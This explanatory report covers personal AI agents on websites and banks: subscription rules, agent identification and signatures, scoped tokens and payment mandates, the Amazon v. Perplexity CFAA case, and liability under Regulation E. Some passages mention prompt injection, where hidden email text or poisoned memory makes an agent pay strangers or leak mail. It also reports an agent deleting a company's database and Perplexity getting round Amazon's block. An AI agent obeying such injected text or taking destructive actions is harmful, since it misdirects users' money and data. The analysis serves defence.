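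The timing makes a competitive motive plausible but doesn't prove it, since the cost problem would have existed whoever employed Steinberger. If Anthropic had wanted to keep Claude out of OpenClaw, it could have refused API keys too. It seems to have been competing over who gets the discount. But a harness that costs many times more to run has to be much better than Claude Code to attract users.

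### Is OpenClaw safer on an API key?

Suppose the user with the $84 electricity bill switches OpenClaw from her Claude subscription to an API key. If paying the bill takes 15 requests at three cents each, she now pays 45 cents in API fees. But the agent still has the same access to her mailbox and bank account, and the same hidden sentence in an email could still fool it.

One safety reason to keep people in the developer's own harness is that an outside one may lack the protections built into Claude Code or ChatGPT. But Anthropic tells outside developers to use API keys, which also let them build a harness without those protections. Even when OpenClaw works through Claude Code, OpenClaw controls the approvals, according to its guide.

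Other protections apply wherever the model is used. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) covers people who use its apps, API customers and the users of other companies' products. The company also monitors use and can block some outputs as the model produces them. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) forbids, for example, using any agent to track people without notice or consent. These rules address harm much more directly than the rule on logins, and they don't depend on how the customer pays.

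Anthropic loses some information when people leave its apps. Its study of agent autonomy showed that the company can see much more of how people supervise Claude Code than of how they supervise other companies' agents. Better information could help Anthropic find dangerous habits, but would also help it improve a product that competes with OpenClaw. Switching to API keys doesn't restore this information.

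The strongest security argument for the restrictions is the risk of stolen logins. In August the British consultant Grant De Swardt noticed that something was using up his $200-a-month Claude subscription while he wasn't working. Anthropic found that someone had used a stolen session key to create new Claude Code logins, and that a third-party service was running other people's requests on his account, according to Inc. Russia. If legitimate harnesses also identify themselves as Claude Code, Anthropic will find such a service harder to spot. This justifies a rule against outside developers handling logins, and the November ban on resale. But OpenClaw can now let Claude Code handle the login, and the Inc. Russia report doesn't connect OpenClaw to the theft.

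API keys make some abuse easier to notice. De Swardt complained that his subscription showed only a running total, so he couldn't tell which session or task had used the tokens. Organizations that use API keys can see their spending by day and by model. But a stolen key may leave its owner with a larger bill.

Developers also worry about blame. When an agent running in Cursor's harness deleted PocketOS's database, headlines named Claude. Anthropic forbids companies that include Claude Code in their products from implying that Anthropic endorses them. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk, warns that a business with a chatbot built on Claude may be exposed to its own users' behavior. Such terms may protect Anthropic legally, but its reputation would suffer just as much from an accident involving an agent that uses an API key.

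The rule on subscriptions mainly limits Anthropic's costs, with some benefit to account security. It could make accidents either more or less likely. Higher prices may discourage people from leaving agents running unattended, but they may also push people towards cheaper models that are easier to fool. Axios found some users looking at models they could run at home.

### Limits on what a model may do

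Some limits depend on a model's abilities and apply even to customers who pay for each request. OpenAI restricts access to the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra because of the damage their misuse could cause. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 declines some requests about hacking. When it declines one from an OpenClaw user with an API key, Anthropic can pass the request to the older Sonnet 5, according to OpenClaw's guide.

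Governments can impose such limits too. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reports that in June Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the US government put export controls on them for national security reasons. The order affected Anthropic's own apps as much as OpenClaw.

Limits on hacking might have helped in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, but they do little to protect someone whose agent pays bills, because an agent needs no special ability to send $84 to the wrong account.

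### Bans on work computers

Employers and governments have restricted OpenClaw itself, whatever model it runs on. In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office computers. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* cites unnamed people with knowledge of the notices. Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, and one person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required prior approval.

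The stated concern was security, because OpenClaw can reach so much private data. This is a better safety reason than any that Anthropic or Google gave for restricting subscriptions. An employer also has a stronger right to forbid an agent on its own computers, which may hold the records of customers who never agreed to the agent's use. Beijing may also have a second motive, since The Straits Times reports that the government worries about losing control of an important technology.

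China banned OpenClaw from government computers, but a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for companies that develop OpenClaw apps, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. China's National Vulnerability Database advised users to run the latest official version, grant as few permissions as possible, keep the activity log on, and avoid running OpenClaw from an administrator account or installing skills that require passwords. Following this advice would give the agent less power to do harm, whether it ran on a subscription or an API key.

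## How agents are identified, limited and blocked

When an agent tries to pay the $84 electricity bill, the bank wants to know which software it is dealing with (identity), whether the customer authorized that software (authorization), and whether she wants this particular payment (intent). Establishing one of these may not establish the others. An agent can prove that it is Muse even if a thief is giving it orders, and an agent the customer did authorize may be following instructions hidden in an email.

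| Mechanism | Which software is this? | Did the user authorize it? | Did she want this action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the web request | The software's own claim | No answer | No answer |
| Human test, such as a CAPTCHA | Suggests only whether a person is there | No answer | No answer |
| Behavioral detection | An estimate | No answer | No answer |
| Signed request | Shows where the signer publishes its key | No answer | No answer |
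| Password | No answer | Shows only that the visitor has the password | No answer |
| Scoped token | Usually names the app she approved | Yes, for the listed actions | Only that the action is on the list |
| Signed payment mandate | Can name the agent | Yes | Yes, within the limits she signed |
| Approval prompt | No answer | No answer | Yes, if she reads it |

### Labels and human tests

Browsers and crawlers send websites a label, called a user agent string, with each request. A site can list labels in a file named robots.txt and state which pages each may fetch. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* found that Amazon's file listed 99 agents, including one of Google's shopping agents, that may not fetch any page on the site. Meta's agent, Muse, wasn't among them because Meta has not published a label for it. Meta wrote at launch that Muse's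 browsing "will appear as your activity". Amazon recognized Muse anyway but has not explained how.

Labels are also easy to fake, and software can ignore robots.txt. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a fuller label stating the agent's identity, the user it represents and its intent. A token would show that the user had delegated the task, and a signature would back up the identity. The stated intent is less reliable because it comes from the agent, and an agent fooled by the false electricity bill would state that it was paying the electricity bill.

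CAPTCHAs look for signs that a visitor is human. Passing one is little evidence of authorization, since a thief can solve it too. A user can also solve the puzzle and then let her agent continue. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, officially supports this kind of handover. According to Engadget, its checkout lets compatible agents submit an order once the buyer confirms it, and returns control to her for any required login steps. Her confirmation gives the shop some evidence that she wants that particular order.

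### A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate

Behavioral detection looks for patterns that are rare among people. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) lists some, including a high volume of requests, very short gaps between them, and an apparent attempt to copy the entire site. These signs work well for detecting crawlers, but they may miss an agent that opens only five pages to pay a bill.

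Sites can also compare fingerprints, which are combinations of technical details about a visitor's browser and connection. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), researchers collected AI agents' fingerprints by sending the agents to websites set up to record visitors. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a similar system for identifying which agent made a visit.

Even a good agent detector stops many people. Suppose an online shop has 1,000,000 sessions, 2% of them by agents, and its detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It flags 19,000 of the 20,000 agents and 9,800 of the 980,000 people, so about a third of the visitors it stops are human. This share depends heavily on how common agents are. If a is the share of sessions by agents, d the share of agents caught and f the share of people wrongly flagged, the human share is f(1 − a) / [f(1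 − a) + da].

| Sessions by agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Human share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 84% |
| 2% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| 20% | 190,000 | 8,000 | 4% |

The 2% is only an assumption. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare's chief executive reported in June 2026 that automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content. That figure covers all bots, including search engines, and it counts requests, so it doesn't show what share of a shop's sessions come from personal agents.

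The shop could make its detector more cautious. If it flagged 0.1% of people and caught 70% of agents, it would stop 980 people and 14,000 agents, and let 6,000 agents through. The right balance depends on what the agents might do. A bank worried about theft may accept more false alarms than a shop that loses a sale with each one.

A detector can correctly identify an agent and still block one that the site wants to allow, as Walmart and Zillow have found. If half of the 20,000 agents in the example came from the shop's partners, the detector would block 9,500 of those partner agents as well as the 9,800 people. Two-thirds of the visitors it blocked would then be ones the shop wanted.

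Most people can pass a human test and carry on, but an invited agent gets stuck there. Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026), relaying a report by The Verge, quotes Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, as saying that agents set off defenses meant for programs that try to scam or hack. He expects the blocks to make browsing more annoying for people too. Reddit users also report that Google has cited "suspicious activity" when blocking accounts that use Muse. These are self-reports, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

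### From a key to a verified request

A shop could let its partners' agents skip the human test if they could prove their identity. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a standard for this, called Web Bot Auth. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. The method uses a private key to create signatures and a matching public key that anyone can use to check them.

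1. The agent's provider creates the two keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. It publishes the public key at a web address, for example on its own domain.
3. For each request, the agent signs a short text that includes the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
4. The agent sends the request with the signature and the address of the key.
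5. The site fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has saved, and checks the signature.
6. If the signature is valid, the site applies its own rules to that address, such as admitting the agent or limiting its number of requests.

An agent signs a piece of text with its company's private key, and the site uses the matching public key to check the signature against the text. The check fails if anyone changes the text or signs it with a different private key. A thief's program that claims to be a company's agent therefore can't produce a valid signature without that company's private key. Website owners can leave the checking to a company that handles their traffic. Akamai, for example, verifies the signature and then lets the site allow, challenge, delay or block the agent.

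### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at a certain address signed the text. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request. If the address is on Meta's domain, the site can reasonably conclude that Meta vouches for the key, but it can learn very little from an unfamiliar address. An agent following a stranger's hidden instructions would still produce a valid signature.

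*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use a verified agent's identity, and argues for a separate check that a language model is taking part. This check could be useful to a service meant only for AI agents, but a bank has little reason to care, because a wrong payment does the same damage whether a model or a script sent it.

The signature may not cover the details of the action either. At a minimum, it covers the site's name but not the page or the contents of the request. If someone changed $84 to $8,400 on the way to the bank, the signature would still be valid, though encrypting the connection normally prevents such tampering. An agent can also sign a digest, a short code computed from the contents, but the draft doesn't require this. Anyone who copied a minimal signature could reuse it on the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures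 expire within 24 hours.

They also provide no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The provider can remove it from the published list, but sites will accept it until they refresh their saved copies of the list. In the draft's example, a site can keep its copy for a day.

Signatures are more useful for admitting agents than for blocking them. A shop can admit signed requests from a partner, but an agent it has blocked can return with a new address or no signature. The shop can't refuse all unsigned requests, because most people's browsers don't sign them. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* lists refusing unsigned requests as a common mistake. The shop therefore still needs its detector, and signatures don't help the 9,800 people the detector wrongly flagged.

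### Cloudflare's new default

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, has made it easier for website owners to block agents. Cloudflare (2026) defines an "Agent" as automated activity carried out in real time on a person's behalf. Since 15 September, its default settings for domains that newly join Cloudflare have blocked agents and AI training crawlers from pages with ads, but allowed search crawlers. Owners can change these settings.

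*Your site, your rules*, a Cloudflare blog post by Lee and Becker, explains that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. Cloudflare's default for pages with ads is therefore openly meant to protect human attention and the money it brings in. Lee and Becker do not claim that agents on those pages are unsafe. Cloudflare treats checkout on a customer's behalf as a separate category, but an agent may have to get through product pages with ads to reach the checkout.

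Cloudflare's default setting probably doesn't explain the trouble at Walmart and Zillow, whose websites are much older than the setting. It also can't stop an agent that Cloudflare doesn't recognize, so a site may block an agent that identifies itself while letting in one that poses as an ordinary browser.

Lee and Becker want agents to get more access for being honest. Cloudflare gives "Verified" status to bots whose operators represent themselves honestly and don't abuse their access. Until July 2026, it allowed all verified bots by default. Now verification only makes a bot eligible, and each website's settings for that type of bot determine whether it gets in. This gives website owners more control but weakens the incentive for agent makers to identify their agents. Amazon's robots.txt weakens it further by refusing 99 agents by name.

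### Tokens, read-only access and connectors

Authorization limits what an agent can do once it has access to a system. Khoo and colleagues recommend access controls partly because they limit the damage, or "blast radius", if an agent fails or an attacker takes it over. The bank or website that issues a scoped token enforces the token's limits, so they hold even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

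To get such a token, the user's agent sends her to the bank's own website, where she logs in without giving the agent her password. She then sees a list of the permissions the agent wants. If she agrees, the bank gives the agent a token and checks every later request against the list.

Read-only open banking lets an agent view an account, but the bank rejects any request to send money. A false bill might still lead the agent to give the account holder bad advice, but the agent couldn't pay it. If the agent could also send messages, it could reveal the account balance to a stranger.

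Connectors that use the Model Context Protocol can have the same kinds of limits. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the protocol's login rules prohibit an older method in which an app collected the user's password and exchanged it for a token. But IBTimes UK points out that Charles Schwab's own permissions, not the protocol, will stop agents from moving money through its planned connector.

An agent that controls a user's browser could also press "Agree" on her bank's permission page. The bank could prevent this by asking her to confirm on a device the agent can't operate, but that may be hard to arrange if the agent also controls her phone.

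### A $90 mandate for the electricity bill

A permission such as "make payments" is far too broad for an agent that only needs to pay one bill. A payment mandate limits the agent to a named payee, amount and period, and the user signs those terms with a cryptographic key, usually on their phone. Google proposed signed mandates for agents' purchases in September 2025, in its Agent Payments Protocol.

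Suppose the user opens her bank's app, chooses the electricity supplier from her saved payees, and sets a cap of $90 and an expiry of one day. Her phone signs the mandate, and the bank keeps a copy. When the agent asks to pay $84, the bank checks the signature, the payee, the time and the total paid so far. The cap has to apply to the total, because an agent stuck in a loop could otherwise pay $84 repeatedly.

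| Failure described earlier | Does the mandate stop it? |
|---|---|
| The agent confuses two payees with similar names | Yes, because the bank pays only the supplier she chose |
| A false bill gives a stranger's account number | Yes, if she took the payee from her saved list and not from the email |
| The agent sends $8,400 | Yes. It can overpay by $6 at most |
| The agent moves $24 from savings to cover the bill | Yes, because the mandate doesn't allow transfers between her accounts. The bill may go unpaid |
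| A poisoned memory makes the agent pay a stranger every month | Yes, because of both the payee and the expiry |
| Hidden text makes the agent forward her private emails | No. The mandate doesn't limit access to her mailbox |
| The agent deletes emails while filing the bill | No |

The mandate also wouldn't stop the agent from paying a bill she meant to dispute. It wouldn't limit the agent at all if she had given the agent her bank password as well.

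If the payment goes wrong, the mandate gives the bank a record of what she agreed to. This would help with the liability disputes that worry banks, because she could show that she never authorized a payment to anyone else.

But setting up a one-day mandate takes her about as long as paying the bill. To save time, she would need a longer one, such as $90 a month for a year, which would let a faulty agent send the supplier up to $1,080. Many people already have much the same arrangement, without AI, through automatic bill payments.

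Mandates would be more useful for purchases where the user wants the agent to choose the seller. The user can't name the payee in advance, so the mandate has to limit the agent mainly through its cap and expiry. Muse's one-time card numbers are a step in this direction, though they don't ensure that the agent buys the right thing. Stacked Marketer's *The agent is now the customer, and search is keeping the conversation* reports that Muse gets them through Link, a Stripe payment service that also covers Muse under its purchase protections.

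### What the controls cost users

If a bank gives agents read-only access, customers who want an agent to pay their bills have no approved way to do it. Some will give the agent their password, as many of the customers in Axios's report on agents in bank accounts had done. The bank may then try harder to detect agents, and agent makers may respond by making theirs look more human. That would help thieves by making their programs harder to detect.

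Identification also gives power to whoever decides which identities count. Anyone can publish a key for Web Bot Auth without asking permission, but if websites accept only the agents on a list, whoever keeps that list controls access to them. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth". It would deter a careless agent maker, but if Cloudflare removed a small company by mistake, that company could lose access to a large part of the web. Cloudflare says it is making its verification process more open and transparent.

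Open-source agents are at a particular disadvantage. Meta can keep a private key on the servers where Muse runs, but the OpenClaw project can't put one in software that anybody can download. *AI Identity* notes that anyone who copies an agent can copy its key too, and that cryptography can't tell the copies apart. Each person who runs OpenClaw at home would therefore need their own key, which few websites would have a reason to trust.

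That key would also make its owner easier to track. If she signed every visit with a key published on her personal website, a clinic's site and a newspaper could both tell that the same agent had visited. Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or a role, and warn against tying one to an individual. Sending the user's identity with each request, as *Towards an Agent-First Web* suggests, would be worse for privacy on sites she now reads without logging in, but would make little difference at her bank, which already knows who she is. Lee and Becker admit that Cloudflare's trust system may not work for people who can't "afford to be identifiable".

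Rescorla and Barnes propose anonymous credentials for agents. An agent registers with an organization they call an anchor, which checks that it meets certain conditions. The agent can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else, to show a website that the anchor approved it. The website learns which anchor approved the agent but not which agent it is, and it can still limit how many requests each agent makes.

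In return, the website gives up some control, because it can't use these credentials to block a particular agent or review what that agent did. Attacks that try many stolen passwords also become harder to spot. The anchors would also be gatekeepers. One possible condition Rescorla and Barnes mention is a payment of $100, which is negligible for Meta but more than the electricity bill for someone who runs a single agent at home. Their proposal is at an early stage, and they say it has not had significant security analysis.

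### Adoption in late 2026

Nobody seems to have published a count of the websites that check signatures or the agents that send them. In September 2026, a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, adopted Web Bot Auth as its first document. It is still a draft, and this version expires on 5 March 2027. According to specification.website, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity publish keys, but few services can verify them. Cloudflare is one that can. More than 20% of domains use Cloudflare and could use its checks, but that figure doesn't measure how many do.

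Connectors are more common. Stein counted 19,388 working connectors, including 1,578 that could make payments. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in late September, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes*. These figures don't show how many connections have narrow permissions or how often people use them.

Most approved routes at the large American banks still only let agents read data, so a JPMorgan customer, for example, can't yet give an agent anything like the $90 mandate.

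## What the law lets an operator forbid

When an agent gets past an operator's technical block, the operator may ask a court to keep it out. In the United States, the main test so far is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over the Comet browser, whose agent can shop on Amazon's website. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorized computer access. In August 2026 an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to win on that basis, though the case continues. Separate laws cover who pays when an agent loses a customer's money, and whether a company with its own assistant may shut out its rivals.

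### Amazon sues over Comet

Amazon wanted Comet's agent to identify itself with a user agent string, which would also have let Amazon block it. Perplexity chose not to send one. The early events below are Amazon's allegations, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The accounts of later events come mainly from Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), FindLaw (2026), MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), Constantin, and two reports by Eslinger (2026) for the legal news service Law360.

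| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | Amazon puts up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Perplexity releases an update within 24 hours that gets past it |
| September 2025 | Amazon twice tells Perplexity's chief executive that Comet has no permission |
| 31 October 2025 | Amazon sends a formal letter demanding that Perplexity stop |
| November 2025 | Amazon sues |
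| 9 March 2026 | Judge Maxine Chesney grants a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep Comet's agent out while the case continues |
| 17 March | The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspends the order before it takes effect |
| 4 August | A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit cancels the injunction |
| 18 August | Amazon asks the full court to rehear the appeal |
| 10 September | The court refuses |
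| 21 September | Amazon files an amended complaint |
| 20 November | Perplexity asks Judge Chesney's court to dismiss it |
| By 1 December | A judge removes some of Amazon's claims but lets those about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed |

Chesney found strong evidence that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Amazon had also documented more than $5,000 in costs and many hours of staff time spent on tools to block Comet, according to ABC Color's *Un juez prohíbe temporalmente a la IA de Perplexity realizar compras* (2026). She still considered the question close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

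### Who entered Amazon's computers?

To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or went beyond its authorization, and so obtained information. Amazon must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The appeals court considered only whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers at all. It looked at what happens when someone asks Comet to find a product:

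1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The agent takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers work out the next step and send an instruction back to the agent.
4. The agent carries out the instruction in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again if it needs another page.

Perplexity's servers exchange messages with the user's computer but never with Amazon's. The court concluded that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's system itself.

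Amazon argued that the agent's actions were still Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers direct the agent. The court rejected this too. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, which means a person or a company, and the judges called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was the person using it. According to Mondaq, Perplexity had compared its agent to the browser function that fills in a saved address.

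That comparison understates the agent's role, because an autofill function doesn't choose a product. A user who asks for a phone charger may never see the instructions that Perplexity sends, but she has an Amazon account and asked for the charger. The court preferred to treat her as the one who entered, partly because the CFAA is also a criminal law. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity had entered illegally, its users might be guilty of helping, and the judges thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to criminalize shopping with an AI browser.

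The court took its definition of access from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court said that access means entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or folder. In that case, a police officer took money to look up a license plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper.

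*Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided by the Ninth Circuit in 2016, was Amazon's best precedent. Power ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and it kept using Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power liable, so a user's permission did not outweigh the operator's refusal. But Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The judges in the Comet case did not overrule the earlier decision. An operator's refusal may therefore still outweigh the user's consent if a court finds that the agent's maker, rather than the user, accessed the site.

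### An agent on its maker's servers

The ruling depends heavily on where the agent's browser runs, so Meta can't simply rely on it to defend Muse.

| Agent | Which computer contacts the website | The maker's position under the CFAA after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comet on a desktop computer | The user's | Probably not liable, on the facts the court considered |
| OpenClaw on a computer at home | The user's | Probably at least as safe as Perplexity, since the project's volunteers don't send the agent instructions |
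| Muse | Meta's | Untested, with a greater risk of liability |

If a user asks Muse to pay her electricity bill, one of Meta's computers requests the bank's web pages. The bank could argue that Meta has entered its computers, just as Power entered Facebook's, and that the customer's consent is not enough. Cooley also sees more risk for agents that do not route their requests through the customer's computer.

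Meta could reasonably reply that the virtual machine is a computer the user borrows, and that she still gives the orders. In comments published with McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a copyright case about Cablevision, which recorded television programs on its own equipment when customers pressed a button. The court decided that the customers had made the copies. But Goldman also recalls that Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against RMG, whose software let ticket brokers grab scarce tickets. RMG had apparently passed the brokers' requests through many internet addresses, which made the requests harder to block. The more a company does to keep its agent running and undetected, the more likely a court may be to treat the company as the one acting.

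The agent's independence could also matter. The court declined to decide what would happen if an AI developer had more control over its agent than Perplexity did. A user who asks for one phone charger has clearly sent the agent to Amazon. If she tells it in January to "keep the house stocked" and it opens an account with a new shop in June, it is less clear who sent it there. An agent that does something its user has forbidden would be even harder to describe as merely her tool.

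Where an agent's browser runs is a poor guide to how dangerous the agent is. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers nevertheless advise agent makers to avoid connecting their own systems directly to other companies' websites. If makers follow this advice, more agents will run inside people's own browsers, where they may be logged in to many accounts and are hard for websites to recognize. But a local browser can also keep passwords off the maker's servers.

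### Amazon's case: identify yourself and protect the data

Amazon's complaint about honesty is hard to dismiss. Amazon says it told Perplexity that agents must act openly in its store and that Comet wasn't allowed there. By Amazon's account, a Perplexity executive answered that Comet was not "agentic", although the company advertised it that way. Amazon then built a barrier, and Perplexity bypassed it within a day. If this account is right, Perplexity knew that Amazon had refused and kept using Comet there while disguising it. Even someone who thinks Amazon should admit agents could reasonably object to that.

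Amazon also says that it has to protect customers' accounts. In its October letter, Amazon (2025) pointed out that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories, while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon argued that it couldn't manage the risk from an agent that avoided identifying itself. This argument has some force even if the customer consents, because she may not have read Perplexity's terms, and Amazon's staff will have to help if a thief gets into her account.

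The letter's complaint about a worse shopping experience is weaker, because a customer who minds can stop using Comet. For example, Amazon objected that Comet did not offer to add products to an existing delivery.

Amazon had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not later repair, and the appeals court found its evidence weak. The judges thought that if the agent picked a poor product, users who had chosen the agent would blame it, not Amazon. They also found the evidence of cybersecurity risk limited, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Brave's researchers had already shown that the danger is real with their attack on Comet, but the judges were assessing what Amazon had submitted. Amazon has told the courts that the tool is "uniquely reckless", as quoted in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, and it could still try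 to prove this at a trial with better evidence.

### The user's right to choose her tools

Perplexity's lawyer, Chris Michel, told the appeals court that Amazon was suing "simply because Amazon wanted its own customers to access its website its preferred way", according to Courthouse News' *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon*. Customers are entitled to see their own orders and buy things with their own money, and Perplexity argues that they should also be able to choose the software they use to do it. The company also accuses Amazon of protecting its adverts and says that users' credentials stay on their own devices, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

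The digital rights group EFF, joined by Firefox maker Mozilla, made a broader argument about who controls the web. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) says that Congress wrote the CFAA to stop break-ins, and had in mind films like *WarGames*, in which a teenager gets into a military computer. EFF argues that if Amazon could use the same law against a browser, any website could veto tools that don't suit its business. It adds that anyone can see most of Amazon's pages without logging in, and that Comet handles login cookies the same way Chrome and Firefox do. The judges said this technical account described the system "most clearly".

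EFF's comparison with ordinary browsers works well for cookies but less well for the agent, because Chrome doesn't send a picture of the customer's order history to an outside company to decide where to click next. The brief responds that the agent sends such a picture only if the user opens the page or tells the agent to.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute were concerned about journalists and researchers, who often need automated tools to study large websites. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) mentions claims that Amazon inflated list prices to make its Prime Day discounts look bigger. Checking this by hand across thousands of products would take far too long. If a website could turn its objections into a criminal matter, it could frighten off the people investigating it. The Knight First Amendment Institute called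 the August decision a win for "user control".

A program that only reads prices can do less damage than an agent that can spend money, so a rule that suits journalists might be too loose for shopping agents. But the CFAA is a clumsy way to distinguish the two. It carries criminal penalties, and Amazon's theory depended on whether Amazon had given permission, not on what the agent did after gaining access. A narrower rule could require agents to identify themselves, or hold their makers responsible for insecure handling of passwords, without letting websites refuse every tool they dislike.

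The appeals court also sided with consumer choice. It wrote that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", MediaPost reported. Goldman is less sure that the law should ignore a website owner's clear refusal. He notes that owners need the power to refuse hostile visitors but tend to claim more of it than they need.

### What Amazon can still do

The decision was about a temporary order under two anti-hacking laws, the CFAA and a similar California statute. It didn't establish that Amazon must admit Comet, or settle whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon's losses were large enough. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit's western states are free to disagree.

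Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, as the judges pointed out in a footnote. Its terms for shoppers restrict agents, so it could close the account of a customer who uses a forbidden one. That may be a more effective threat than a lawsuit, since few people want to lose their order history for the sake of using a particular browser. The court's reasoning also leaves the user more exposed, because if she is the one accessing Amazon, she may be the one breaking its rules.

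Contract claims can succeed where the CFAA fails. hiQ Labs collected public profiles from LinkedIn and won a major victory under the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit in 2022. But a lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray. Such a claim is easiest against a company that has accepted the website's terms. An agent's maker may not have accepted them, so Amazon might instead have to argue that the maker induced customers to break their agreements. Wilson Sonsini also mentions possible claims for interfering with Amazon's property or bypassing technical protections on copyrighted material.

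Amazon can also keep blocking agents. It blocked Muse ten days after the court refused to rehear the appeal, and nothing in the August ruling prevented this. The ruling leaves open whether an agent's maker may lawfully bypass such a block.

The amended complaint may reopen part of a question the appeals court seemed to have answered. Constantin reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling rested on the finding that those servers never contact Amazon's, so evidence against that finding could change the result. The claims about iPhones and iPads may also depend on how the agent works on those devices. A phone app may be set up differently from a desktop browser, and the August decision covered only the system described to the judges.

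Eslinger reported that, at the November hearing, the judge also thought a claim about actions by Perplexity's own employees might be viable. This would be consistent with the August ruling, because an employee who entered Amazon's website to test or adjust the agent would be accessing it personally, with no customer in between. Eslinger's second report suggests that Amazon's case can continue because the judge let some claims proceed. Amazon still has to prove its allegations.

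### Who bears the loss if the agent had the password?

If an agent sends a bank customer's money to the wrong place, her rights depend on the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it. Both cover only personal accounts. When a thief makes an electronic transfer, the customer usually loses no more than $50 if she reports a stolen card or password within two business days of finding out. Her loss can rise to $500 if she takes longer. It can be unlimited for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the thief's first transfer, if she still hasn't reported it.

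These limits apply only to "unauthorized" transfers. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, she is fully liable until then, even if the person, such as a relative or co-worker, goes beyond what she allowed.

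It probably doesn't help the customer that regulators wrote this rule with people in mind and an agent is not a person. If a court treated the agent as her tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in the Comet case, she would count as having made the transfer herself. If it decided that the agent's maker made the transfer, the bank could answer that she had given that company her password. The reasoning that protects her freedom to use an agent on Amazon could therefore leave her responsible for the loss when the agent makes a mistake at the bank.

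| What goes wrong | Who probably bears the loss under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent sends the electricity supplier $8,400 instead of $84 | The customer, though she can ask the supplier or the agent's maker for the money |
| She tells the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers, but it makes another | The bank has a much weaker case for charging her, especially if a company runs the agent |
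| A thief steals her password from the agent maker's servers and empties her account | The bank, apart from her capped share, if she reports it in time |
| Hidden text in an email makes the agent pay a stranger | Unsettled |

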